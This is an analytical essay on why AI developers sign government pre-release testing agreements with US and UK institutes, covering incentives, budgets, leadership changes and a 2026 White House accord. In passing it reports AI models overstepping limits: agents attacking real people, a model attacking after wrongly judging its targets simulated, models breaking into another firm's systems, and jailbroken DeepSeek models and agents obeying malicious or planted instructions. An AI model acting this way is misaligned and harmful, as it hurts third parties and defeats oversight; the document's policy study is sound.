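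Meta's models are also capable enough for the tests to be useful. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) puts the model, before safeguards, at the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers, and states that Meta cannot rule out the same for cybersecurity. In biology, the model was close to the leaders, scoring 52.0 on a test of virology knowledge against 52.1 for GPT-5.5. It was well behind on the harder cyber tests. On CyberGym it scored 59.0, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.8. On CyScenarioBench it scored 0.5, while GPT-5.5 scored 26.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6.

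That difference may matter, because Washington's worry in 2026 was hacking. The August meeting was about measuring the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models, according to *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Meta had less to fear and less to learn from such measurements than OpenAI or Anthropic. The government's biology testers might have been more useful to Meta, but it had hired consultants with decades of experience in biosecurity. Its evaluation report has sections on third-party red-teaming, though none devoted to government tests. Meta evidently thought it could manage without CAISI.

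Pressure does not seem to have worked on Meta. The request became public 11 days after the government told Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and Meta responded with a conciliatory statement, but five months later it had still not announced a signature. One possible reason is that Meta can protect itself by lobbying Trump directly. Mark Zuckerberg had joined the lobbying against the executive order in May. In August he spoke to Trump by phone and opposed a plan for a national AI regulator, according to a White House official cited in a Politico story that The Next Web relayed. One model for the regulator was FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms and is funded by them.

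A company whose chief executive can call the president may face a low chance of a restriction whether or not it signs. In the earlier formula, the difference between q_out and q_in is then close to zero, so a larger H makes little difference. Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court, had no such protection and offered the government much more.

Meta's reluctance extends beyond CAISI and this administration. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed it. Meta seems to dislike open-ended commitments to outside bodies, and it may want a narrower contract with CAISI than its rivals accepted.

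### What a holdout saves by staying out

For most developers, the main drawback of signing is probably delay. Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that slowing a release by even a month would put America's lead over China at risk, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg privately told Trump he opposes* (2026). Delay also matters among American companies, which compete closely. In the first days of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta all released models, and OpenAI announced one was coming soon. If a model would have led its rivals for 90 days, a 30-day wait removes a third of its lead. The wait matters much less if every rival accepts it too, but a developer whose competitors have all signed gets a head start by staying out.

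The delay from testing depends on which version of a model the government wants. If testers accept an early version, they can work while the company finishes the product. Under the August framework, officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, so most of the testing would have to come at the end. The public descriptions of the CAISI agreements give no fixed testing period, and the agreements may delay a release by less than a month.

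Concern about delay doesn't fully explain Meta's position, because Meta delays its own releases. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that when Meta launched the model in September, it held back the version with the most reasoning power for more safety testing. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company had not yet needed to pause any work over safety but was spending much more on safety. Meta may object more to someone else deciding the length of a delay than to the delay itself.

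Testing also takes up staff time, and under the new framework it may restrict the developer's own use of the model. Nolan cites an Axios report that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments during the review, with detailed access records and limits on access by the company's own employees. Frontier developers use unreleased models for their own research and programming. If the limits are strict, a lab could lose its best internal tool for up to a month, which might hurt it more than the delayed launch.

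Testing also puts a company's secrets at risk. Officials learn what its next product can do and roughly when it will appear, which would be valuable information to competitors and investors. A model with its safeguards removed is also dangerous if someone steals it. Testers can leave for better-paid jobs in the industry, so someone who examines Meta's unreleased model this year might be working for Google next year. They would still remember which methods worked, even if a confidentiality clause forbade leaks.

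An unfavorable finding can hurt a company even if it never becomes news. Once a government tester has described a flaw in writing, the company can no longer claim that it didn't know. If it releases the model anyway and someone gets hurt, the report could become evidence. Meta has particular reason to consider this risk, because people suing it over harm to teenagers have used its internal research against it. No one has said that this risk delayed its agreement.

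Signing is a harder choice for open-weight developers, because testing helps them less and a bad result hurts them more. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, add a filter or ban a dangerous user, and other people can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Testing before release therefore matters more to the public, since it is the last chance to keep a dangerous model out of circulation. However, nearly all the documented benefits of government testing are repairs to safeguards, which users of an open-weight model can strip out. The developer still learns how dangerous the model is, but if it is very dangerous, the company can only retrain it or withhold the weights.

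### Smaller American developers and Mistral

Many smaller developers seem never to have been asked to sign. A few attended the August meeting, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The framework appears to cover only closed models. Companies that publish their weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

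Some companies left out of the agreements saw their exclusion as a threat. They worried that customers would treat participation as a sign of quality, even though the tests have no pass mark, and move to closed models that looked "government-approved". Their concern supports the view that standing matters, and they had no agreement of their own to defend. Others saw an advantage in being left out, since companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles.

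Interest in the framework extends beyond the best-known labs. Nvidia attended the August meeting even though it earns most of its money from chips and publishes many of its own models as open weights. It also needs US government licences to sell advanced chips to China, which is reason enough to accept a White House invitation.

Mistral, the leading French developer, endorsed the Bletchley statement in 2023 but appears in neither American announcement, and the published British memoranda are all with other companies. It releases many of its models as open weights, so both governments can test those without its help. It may also share models with them privately. The British and American governments have little leverage over Mistral, whose main regulator is the EU, and signing the EU's code lets it show European customers and officials that it takes safety seriously. All this makes a separate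 deal with UK AISI or CAISI less valuable to Mistral than to an American company.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have no agreement with CAISI, but CAISI tests their models anyway, because they publish the weights of many of their best ones. The developers spend no staff time on the tests and face no delay, but they get no private warning, no chance to repair a flaw before the results come out and no say in how CAISI describes them.

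CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models shows how a developer without an agreement can have its models' flaws made public. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Software agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Government testers have also got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, but both companies heard about it privately first and could announce the flaws and the repairs together.

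For an American holdout, the risk that CAISI will write a similar report about its models is a weaker reason to sign than it appears. CAISI can examine an open-weight model thoroughly without the developer's permission, but to test a closed model like Muse Spark without an agreement, it would have to use the same service as any customer and would run into the model's refusals. The center has also stopped publishing its own research, and an administration that wants American AI to win abroad has little reason to publish an attack on an American company.

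The absence of Chinese signatures does almost nothing to explain why companies sign. A Chinese company that gave an unreleased model to US national security testers would be in serious trouble at home, and the US government has not publicly invited one to do so.

### The cases compared

The table gives a judgement of how well each explanation fits each case.

| Developer | Agreement with the US center | Tests are useful | Standing | Pressure |
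|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Partly: strong models, but Google and Meta had them too | Well: sells itself as careful | Poorly: did not oppose California's bill and faced no specific threat |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Partly, for the same reason | Well: critics were questioning its safety record | Partly: senators' letter and California's bill |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Poorly in the US, better in Britain, where it began in 2023 | Partly: memorandum followed the Gemini dispute | Partly: signed during the Mythos alarm |
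| Microsoft | May 2026 | Poorly: known more for selling OpenAI's models | Well: sells to companies and governments | Partly: same timing |
| xAI | May 2026 | Partly: frontier models, but no sign that it wanted the findings | Poorly: does not sell on caution | Partly: signed, then lobbied against more |
| Meta | None announced | Poorly: reports high risk before safeguards, yet stays out | Partly: mostly an advertising business | Partly: talks under pressure, no known result |
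| Mistral | None announced | Unclear: many of its models are public anyway | Partly: can use the EU's code instead | Well: neither government has much hold over it |
| Chinese developers | None | Cannot tell: politics rules out signing | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Standing does best, mainly because of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but this is weak evidence. The six large American developers form only three groups, because two agreements came out on one day and three on another. Three groups can be ordered in six ways, so a theory that picked an order at random would be right one time in six. With three such theories, the chance that at least one would be right by luck is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%.

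The judgements in the table are also easy to adjust to fit a known outcome. Someone who wanted to explain Meta's absence by standing could point to its advertising business, and if Meta signed tomorrow, they could point instead to its new business selling model access to software developers. Neither the government nor the companies have published when their talks began, which would be much better evidence than the dates of the press releases. If the talks with Google, Microsoft and xAI started before April 2026, the case that pressure caused those three companies to sign would be much weaker.

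## Whether the two governments can keep supplying the benefits

Whatever led each company to sign, it has reason to keep cooperating only if the testing body can keep supplying the benefits. A developer takes on much of the burden before testing begins, because it has to prepare a version of the model, set up secure access and brief the testers. The testers may then lack the staff to do the work or permission to examine the model. If r is the probability that the benefit arrives, cooperation is worthwhile only when r × (B − S) is greater than C, where B − S is the exclusive benefit and C is the burden. If, for illustration, the exclusive benefit is 5 and the burden is 3, r has to be above 60%.

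Both bodies became less dependable in 2026. The American center had access to the models but little money and no settled leadership, while the British institute had money and staff but lost early access to at least one important American model.

### Money, staff and computers

ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, close to the £66 million a year that UK AISI has given as its funding. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's whole allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, while the British budget would pay for about 320. UK AISI has reported having more than 100 technical staff, so it can also afford computing, grants and outside contractors. Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to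 FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. That would make its budget slightly larger than UK AISI's.

The American figure understates what CAISI can call on, because CAISI also borrows experts through the TRAINS Taskforce who are paid by the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories. The US government as a whole almost certainly knows more than UK AISI does about nuclear weapons and classified cyber operations. But the most useful testing on record, in the summer of 2025, took months of weekly or even daily contact with the developers, which is hard to promise with borrowed experts who have other jobs.

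Security clearances matter for the same subjects, and CAISI also relies on other agencies' staff for these. OpenAI has asked Congress to give CAISI classified computers, which suggests that CAISI is limited by its equipment as well as its staff. UK AISI can use British classified information, but a British clearance does not by itself give access to American classified information, such as the cyber benchmark that the June executive order called for.

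UK AISI is better placed on computing. It has priority access to the British government's research supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 AI chips. It can run open-weight models and develop its own attack tools there without asking a company for help. In the United States, Anthropic promised in June to give government evaluators computing power. That may improve the tests, but outsiders will more easily doubt a tester that depends on the company it is testing.

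CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced systems in two years. These totals don't measure which body does more, because one system can go through several evaluations, and an evaluation can take an afternoon or a summer.

The British institute is therefore the stronger supplier for a developer that mainly wants its safeguards attacked. CAISI's main advantage is that it can bring in people who know classified US information.

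### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director, but he left after four days. IBTimes' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the White House pushed him out because some senior advisers, who had not known about the appointment, worried about his past ties to an AI company.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over the same month. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July without giving a reason. A department official indicated that the appointment had always been interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head on top of his existing job. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks,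 but the post was still vacant in early November.

This turnover probably did little harm to the findings. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI within weeks of Burns's removal, so its staff must have kept negotiating through the change. They also tested Fable 5's new safeguards in June, a few weeks before Fall left.

Expertise is more vulnerable. Many of the people who best understand how frontier models fail have worked for the companies that build them, and Burns's removal gives them a reason to turn down a government job that already pays less. The White House had a reasonable concern, though. OpenAI or xAI might not have wanted a former Anthropic employee to see their unreleased models, and a director without such ties may have made the center look more neutral to them. But officials could have resolved this concern before hiring him.

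A developer also needs to know that the center will keep its promises. An acting director who must also run an entire standards agency can honour an existing contract, but is poorly placed to commit the center to a new two-year research programme.

### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause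 may have been partly about which agency would be in charge.

The pause was still in force in November, although the agencies had finished their testing framework at the start of August. The unfinished framework had been the most obvious reason for the pause. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking about the pause in August. It does not seem to cover work on testing methods, since NIST is still consulting on its draft guide to uplift studies.

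A developer can get just as much technical help from a secret test as from a public one. If CAISI finds a way round a filter, it can send the details to the company's engineers, who can fix the problem whether or not the finding is published. Gizmodo reported that CAISI was expected to continue its internal evaluations and its work with other agencies. Secrecy may make testers more useful to a developer, because the company can show them unfinished safeguards without worrying that the weaknesses will appear in a government report.

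Public credit depends on outsiders being able to learn the result. Suppose CAISI tests one model from each of 100 developers, half get good reports and half get bad ones, and no developer shares a bad report. If every developer with a good report is free to share it, readers can treat silence as bad news. But if secrecy rules stop 40 of the 50 developers with good reports from sharing them, 10 developers publish and 90 stay silent. A silent developer then has a 44% chance (40 in 90) of having done well, compared with 50% for all the developers tested, so readers learn almost nothing from its silence. All 100 developers still receive their findings, but 40 lose the credit they earned, and readers can't easily distinguish them from the 50 with bad reports.

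The real halt is less extreme because developers can still describe the results themselves, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 returned. But readers can no longer check these descriptions against a report from the center, as they could in 2024.

Secrecy also changes what a company misses by not signing. Companies that never signed can learn from CAISI's detailed reports when it publishes them, so S falls when it sends them only to the developer. The halt may therefore have strengthened the technical reason for signing while weakening the reputational one. A company like Meta, which seems wary of outside scrutiny, might prefer a CAISI that publishes less.

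Over several years, though, secrecy could damage the findings too. Outside researchers cannot point out mistakes in a test they have never seen, and scientists who want to publish may prefer to work elsewhere.

UK AISI has continued to publish its findings, including some that embarrass the companies it depends on. After its agents attacked real people in July, it released an incident report within about a week. In October it published a deeper study of Anthropic's model, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The team recreated the original test in simulation and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results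 in models from other companies.

Anthropic can use such a study to improve its training, and other developers can learn from it without taking part. The study also makes British testing more credible, since readers can see that the institute will publish an unflattering result. A developer may still see the publicity as one of the drawbacks of cooperating.

### Reporting to the White House

In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which cited a White House official. The official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to the White House's decisions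 on AI. A senior Commerce official described the situation differently, telling The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the center.

If the Commerce official is right, the White House was already helping to run the center around the time that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed, so shared control did not stop those companies from signing. It would also mean that Cairncross was already helping to run the center when he gave the instruction to stop publishing.

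Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. The two may have been describing the same plan. The center remains part of the Commerce Department. An informal reporting line is hard for Congress to examine because no statute or public order defines it.

The critics who fear softened findings also worry that the White House is politicising technical judgements on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. No one has publicly documented a case of either. The center was never fully independent, since it has always answered to a political appointee, and in 2025 Lutnick used its results on DeepSeek to argue against relying on foreign AI. The halt to public reports makes the new arrangement more worrying, because if the White House did soften a finding,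 outsiders would have no published report to check.

Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument about prominence is good. CAISI could not protect Anthropic from the export controls on Fable 5, but if the center's senior staff work beside the people who decide whether to restrict a model, they can explain a technical finding before the government overreacts to it. That could lower q_in, the chance that a developer that has signed faces a restriction. There was no sign of extra money by early November.

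The effect on legitimacy therefore depends on whose opinion a developer cares about. A CAISI evaluation may now carry more weight with federal agencies and less with foreign governments or Americans who distrust the administration. The move has little direct effect on expertise, although more money would help. The findings could become less useful if companies start to share less. A developer that sends an unreleased model to a standards agency expects engineers to look at it. If it thinks political staff with friends at a rival company might also see the results, it may share only what the contract requires. The 2025 testing was so productive because developers voluntarily shared more than that, including design documents and lists of known weaknesses.

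The new reporting line also depends heavily on individuals. Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar in October. Cairncross, one of the two men who were to supervise the center's officials, left his post within six weeks of the news. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Anthropic may be uneasy about Davies, who comes from the department that blacklisted it.

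### The dispute over British access

UK AISI's main weakness is that the companies it most needs to work with are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. The risk was already clear in June, when the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models. According to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026), White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain.

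Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models. The British institute's July incident, which had brought Anthropic a good deal of bad publicity, may explain the decision, though *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked its decision to the incident.

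A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models first. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan reported that the request came from Cairncross's office and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

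The American official said that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with allies. That reason makes sense for a model that is very good at hacking, since American companies could use the extra weeks to fix their software. It is a weaker reason for delaying tests of biological risks or of a model's safeguards.

The official also called the request "our policy with every new frontier model", although the two governments had tested models jointly in 2024 and UK AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 before its release as recently as that July. City AM reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied already. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that access to Mythos 5.1 was initially limited to US organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

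OpenAI's response is less clear. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, said in September that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. He acknowledged that it had not received Anthropic's latest model but said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) treats these launches as covered by the request and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld within a month. The other reports name only Mythos 5.1, so Kelly's count may be too high.

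An American review that comes first can leave too little time for a British one, even if nobody bans the British review. If a developer has a nearly finished model 35 days before launch and US agencies keep it for 30 days, the maximum early access period in the executive order, UK AISI would have five days to test it.

The request therefore weakened British findings most, because UK AISI can't find flaws in a model it doesn't have. Some of that loss is temporary, since the institute can still attack a model's safeguards after release. Its expertise would erode more slowly, as staff lost touch with the newest systems. Developers learned they could not count on having a British test to cite at their next launch, though the institute's reputation for honest testing did not suffer.

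*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays an 11 October Telegraph report that the US administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Earlier reports had not named Google DeepMind, so the original request may have been wider than Politico knew, or the Telegraph may simply have listed the main developers that work with the institute. According to The Straits Times, representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the story.

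If the report is right, the institute can again look for flaws before release. The reversal also shows that the British government can regain access by lobbying, which should reassure a developer that wants both governments to test its models. But the US government interrupted the arrangement with a request that had no published legal basis, and it could do so again.

Narayan argued in a speech on 12 October that Britain could not rely on technology companies to police themselves. *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he called on developers to do more to identify risks and report incidents, and wanted the UK to build more of its own AI. More British models would eventually reduce the dependence on Washington, but no British-owned company was close to the frontier in 2026. Narayan also planned changes to a cybersecurity bill, which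 Butcher describes as requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches, but those changes would not oblige a developer to give UK AISI a model.

UK AISI has staffing problems too. Koopman reported in September that several employees had taken leave because of stress and received counselling as AI advanced faster than they could comfortably keep up with. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has left. The institute has the money to replace people more easily than CAISI can, but a new recruit would need time to know a developer's safeguards as well as the testers who spent the summer of 2025 attacking them do.

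## Whether access to testing could be made conditional on further commitments

Several developers value government testing and give only staff time and access in return, so a government could try requiring them to accept a further commitment in order to receive or keep the testing. NIST's public descriptions of the American agreements contain no such conditions. Testers may seem poorly placed to demand more, though, since the British government had to lobby Washington in the autumn of 2026, according to the Telegraph, to win back early access to American models.

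### What governments could ask for

Five conditions are the most likely candidates. For three of them, the law already requires some developers to do part of what the condition would ask, so the condition would add only what goes beyond the law. For example, California requires large developers to report safety incidents whether or not anyone tests their models. If a large developer promised CAISI that it would obey that law, it wouldn't have to do anything more than it does now, and the public would gain nothing new.

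| Condition | What the law already requires of some developers | What a testing body could still ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Fix serious findings before release | No duty tied to a tester's findings, though the EU's AI Act has a general duty to reduce serious risks | Repair of the flaws the testers found, or a written reason for leaving them |
| Publish the results | California and Illinois: a summary of risk assessments, including the part outside evaluators played | The testers' own findings and the developer's response |
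| Report safety incidents | California within 15 days; New York within 72 hours from January 2027; the EU as well | Reports sent straight to the testers, with technical detail |
| Accept an external audit | Illinois: every year from 2028 | An earlier start, and a copy of the audit for the testers |
| Delay release until tests end | No such duty | A waiting period with a fixed end |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the state deadlines for reporting incidents. The state laws apply in full only to large developers, so a condition on access to testing could still add duties for smaller ones. It could also impose a duty sooner, since an audit in early 2027 would come a year before Illinois requires one.

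A government would probably most value commitments to fix flaws and to delay release until testing ends. The law covers these conditions less than any others, and they are also likely to burden developers the most. Both are hard to draft. If the testers alone decide which findings are serious, they gain a veto over releases that no legislature gave them. Requiring the developer to fix a flaw or explain why it hasn't would avoid that. A promise to wait also needs a deadline for the testers, or an understaffed center could delay a launch for months.

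Requiring publication raises a different problem in the United States, where the White House has told CAISI to stop issuing public reports. CAISI could still let developers publish its findings, but it could hardly insist that they be open while keeping its own reports secret.

A developer acting alone can also turn a promise into a legal duty. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company wrote into its framework that it would wait for government testers to finish, it could face a penalty for launching early.

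### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
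2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three steps and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Banks check their own risk controls in much the same way. The third step overlaps most with government testing, but auditing controls is different from testing models. An auditor might conclude that a company's monitoring works as designed without finding out whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

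The accord has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police one another. Mark Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

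The White House also did not announce a reward for signing. The published accounts mention no preference in government contracts, relief from state law or extra help from CAISI. A company might have signed to head off regulation, but the threat was weak that day. Trump had just promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord does leave open turning the four steps into law "over time".

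Signing also required little new of the companies, which NPR noted were already doing some of these things or had promised to. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments from the Biden years, developers had agreed to let outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous abilities. They intended those commitments to last until regulation replaced them. Developers have kept signing such pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that accepted ten principles for responsible development in December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. A company's willingness to sign such documents is weak evidence that it would accept a condition that delayed a product.

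The accord became more specific after the White House set up a task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, to oversee it. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Stan lists the dates that the task force and the six companies agreed when they met on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have convened the board committee.

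Semafor's report on the meeting, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that it "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It makes failure easier to see, since in January a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and hiring one is the easy part. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune, Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who audits the auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose an undemanding one.

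Lawsuits may put more pressure on the companies than the accord does. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action because its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A favorable audit could help a company defend itself in court, but unfavorable findings that it ignored could help the plaintiffs. Companies therefore have a reason to take the third step seriously, and possibly to keep the auditor's task narrow.

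Neither the accord nor government testing is a condition of the other. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord without any announced testing agreement with CAISI, while Microsoft has a testing agreement and did not sign. The September meeting was an obvious opportunity for the administration to tie the two together if it had wanted to.

### How much a developer would accept

A simple inequality shows how large a condition a developer would bear. Let B be the benefit of testing that it can't get elsewhere, R the cost of refusing to take part, K the cost of taking part, and C the cost of the added condition. (Earlier formulas used C for the cost of taking part, which is now K.) The developer accepts if

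B + R ≥ K + C

so the most expensive condition it will accept costs B + R − K. Take two invented companies. One is eager: it gains a lot from testing and has an efficient way of working with the testers. The other is a holdout with good private evaluators and a strong dislike of delay.

| Developer | B | R | K | Most costly condition it accepts | Accepts a condition costing 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
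| Eager firm | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Holdout, refusing costs nothing | 3 | 0 | 5 | Never joins | No |
| Holdout, refusing costs 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | No |

If refusing carries no penalty, the holdout stays out even when the government adds no conditions, because its benefit from joining (3) is less than the burden of testing (5). If refusing would mean a loss of 4, perhaps through lost contracts, the holdout joins and will accept a condition with a burden of up to 2. If the government then imposes a uniform condition with a burden of 5, the eager firm still joins because its benefit of 10 exceeds its total burden of 9 (4 for testing and 5 for the condition). The holdout leaves because its benefit of 3 plus the avoided loss of 4 is less than its total burden of 10.

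The government could keep both firms by cutting the condition to 2, but it would then ask the eager firm for 4 less than that firm would give. It could instead get the holdout to accept the full condition by raising the loss from refusing to 7, but the testing bodies don't have the powers to do that.

A condition may be worthwhile even if it drives away a holdout, meaning a developer that would accept testing only without the condition. Suppose the government values testing one developer's models at 10, and values the condition at another 4 for each developer that accepts it. With one eager firm and one holdout, adding the condition lowers the total value from 20 to 14. With three eager firms and one holdout, it raises the total from 40 to 42. Five of the six large American developers have signed agreements with CAISI, which seems to favour a condition, but signing doesn't show how eager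 a company is. Elon Musk's xAI signed and then reportedly lobbied against a voluntary testing framework, so it might leave if CAISI asked for much more. Losing a holdout would also matter more if its models were the most dangerous, because testing them would be worth more than 10.

The biggest weakness in this calculation is that officials don't know the values of K and B. Developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate K and understate B, and governments have never tested their claims by making access to testing conditional on further commitments.

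### The case for attaching conditions

The best argument for attaching conditions to testing access is that testing alone doesn't require developers to fix the problems it finds. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could confirm that the final repairs to its safeguards worked, and no known term of the company's agreements prevented this. A condition requiring either confirmation or a public explanation for releasing without it would have made the finding serve as a safety check.

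Requiring companies to fix serious flaws would also make signing better evidence that a company is careful, because the requirement would burden careless companies more than careful ones and deter more of them from signing.

Two cases offer some evidence that developers would agree to further commitments, though neither quite proves it. In June 2026 Anthropic made its security commitments to the US government, and OpenAI proposed a legal duty to disclose CAISI's findings. But Anthropic was trying to get an export restriction lifted, so the government was relying on a high R rather than the appeal of its tests. OpenAI was describing a law that would also bind its competitors, and a company that would accept a shared duty may still refuse to be the only one that waits.

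Conditions might also be easier to introduce early, before companies come to regard free testing as normal. That time has probably passed for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose first American agreements date from 2024, but not for a developer still negotiating its first agreement, as Meta was in June. A newcomer would reasonably object, however, to stricter terms than its competitors got. CAISI could have added conditions when it renegotiated its first two agreements, but it isn't publicly known whether it did.

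### Why a threat to stop testing is hard to believe

The main objection to attaching conditions is that the government wants access too. Officials test models to find out what is coming, and they learn the most from the most dangerous ones. If a developer refuses a condition, the government can either withhold testing and go without that knowledge or test the model anyway. By then, testing anyway is almost always better for the government, and the developer can predict this, so it refuses the condition.

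A government might refuse to test a model when the developer rejects its condition, to protect its reputation for holding firm. Suppose one refusal persuades other developers to accept a condition worth 3 to the government in each of two later tests, a total gain of 6. Refusing would then make sense for a minor upgrade whose test was worth 2 but not for a frightening new model whose test was worth 10, so the threat works for the models that matter least.

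UK AISI is in an especially weak position to demand further commitments from developers, because the British government's recent lobbying has shown them how much it wants to test their models. In the one public case where a party set new terms for testing, a developer, Anthropic, set them for its outside testers after the incidents of July 2026.

The American government has more leverage, but that leverage lies outside CAISI. Even if CAISI ended an agreement over a broken condition, the National Security Agency could still want access to the same model under Executive Order 14409, and a developer could reasonably expect the White House to side with the NSA. The Congressional Research Service already warns that the voluntary review under the order will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Officials worried about those gaps won't want a condition that widens them.

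A shortage of testers makes the threat to withhold testing a little more believable. CAISI can't spend months working intensively with every developer, so it has to turn some requests down. If two companies want the same team for the summer, the government loses little by choosing the one that has promised to fix what the team finds. But this only works when the models are about equally risky. If the company that refused to make that promise has the more dangerous model, the testers should probably go there first.

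### Withholding the extras and keeping the basic test

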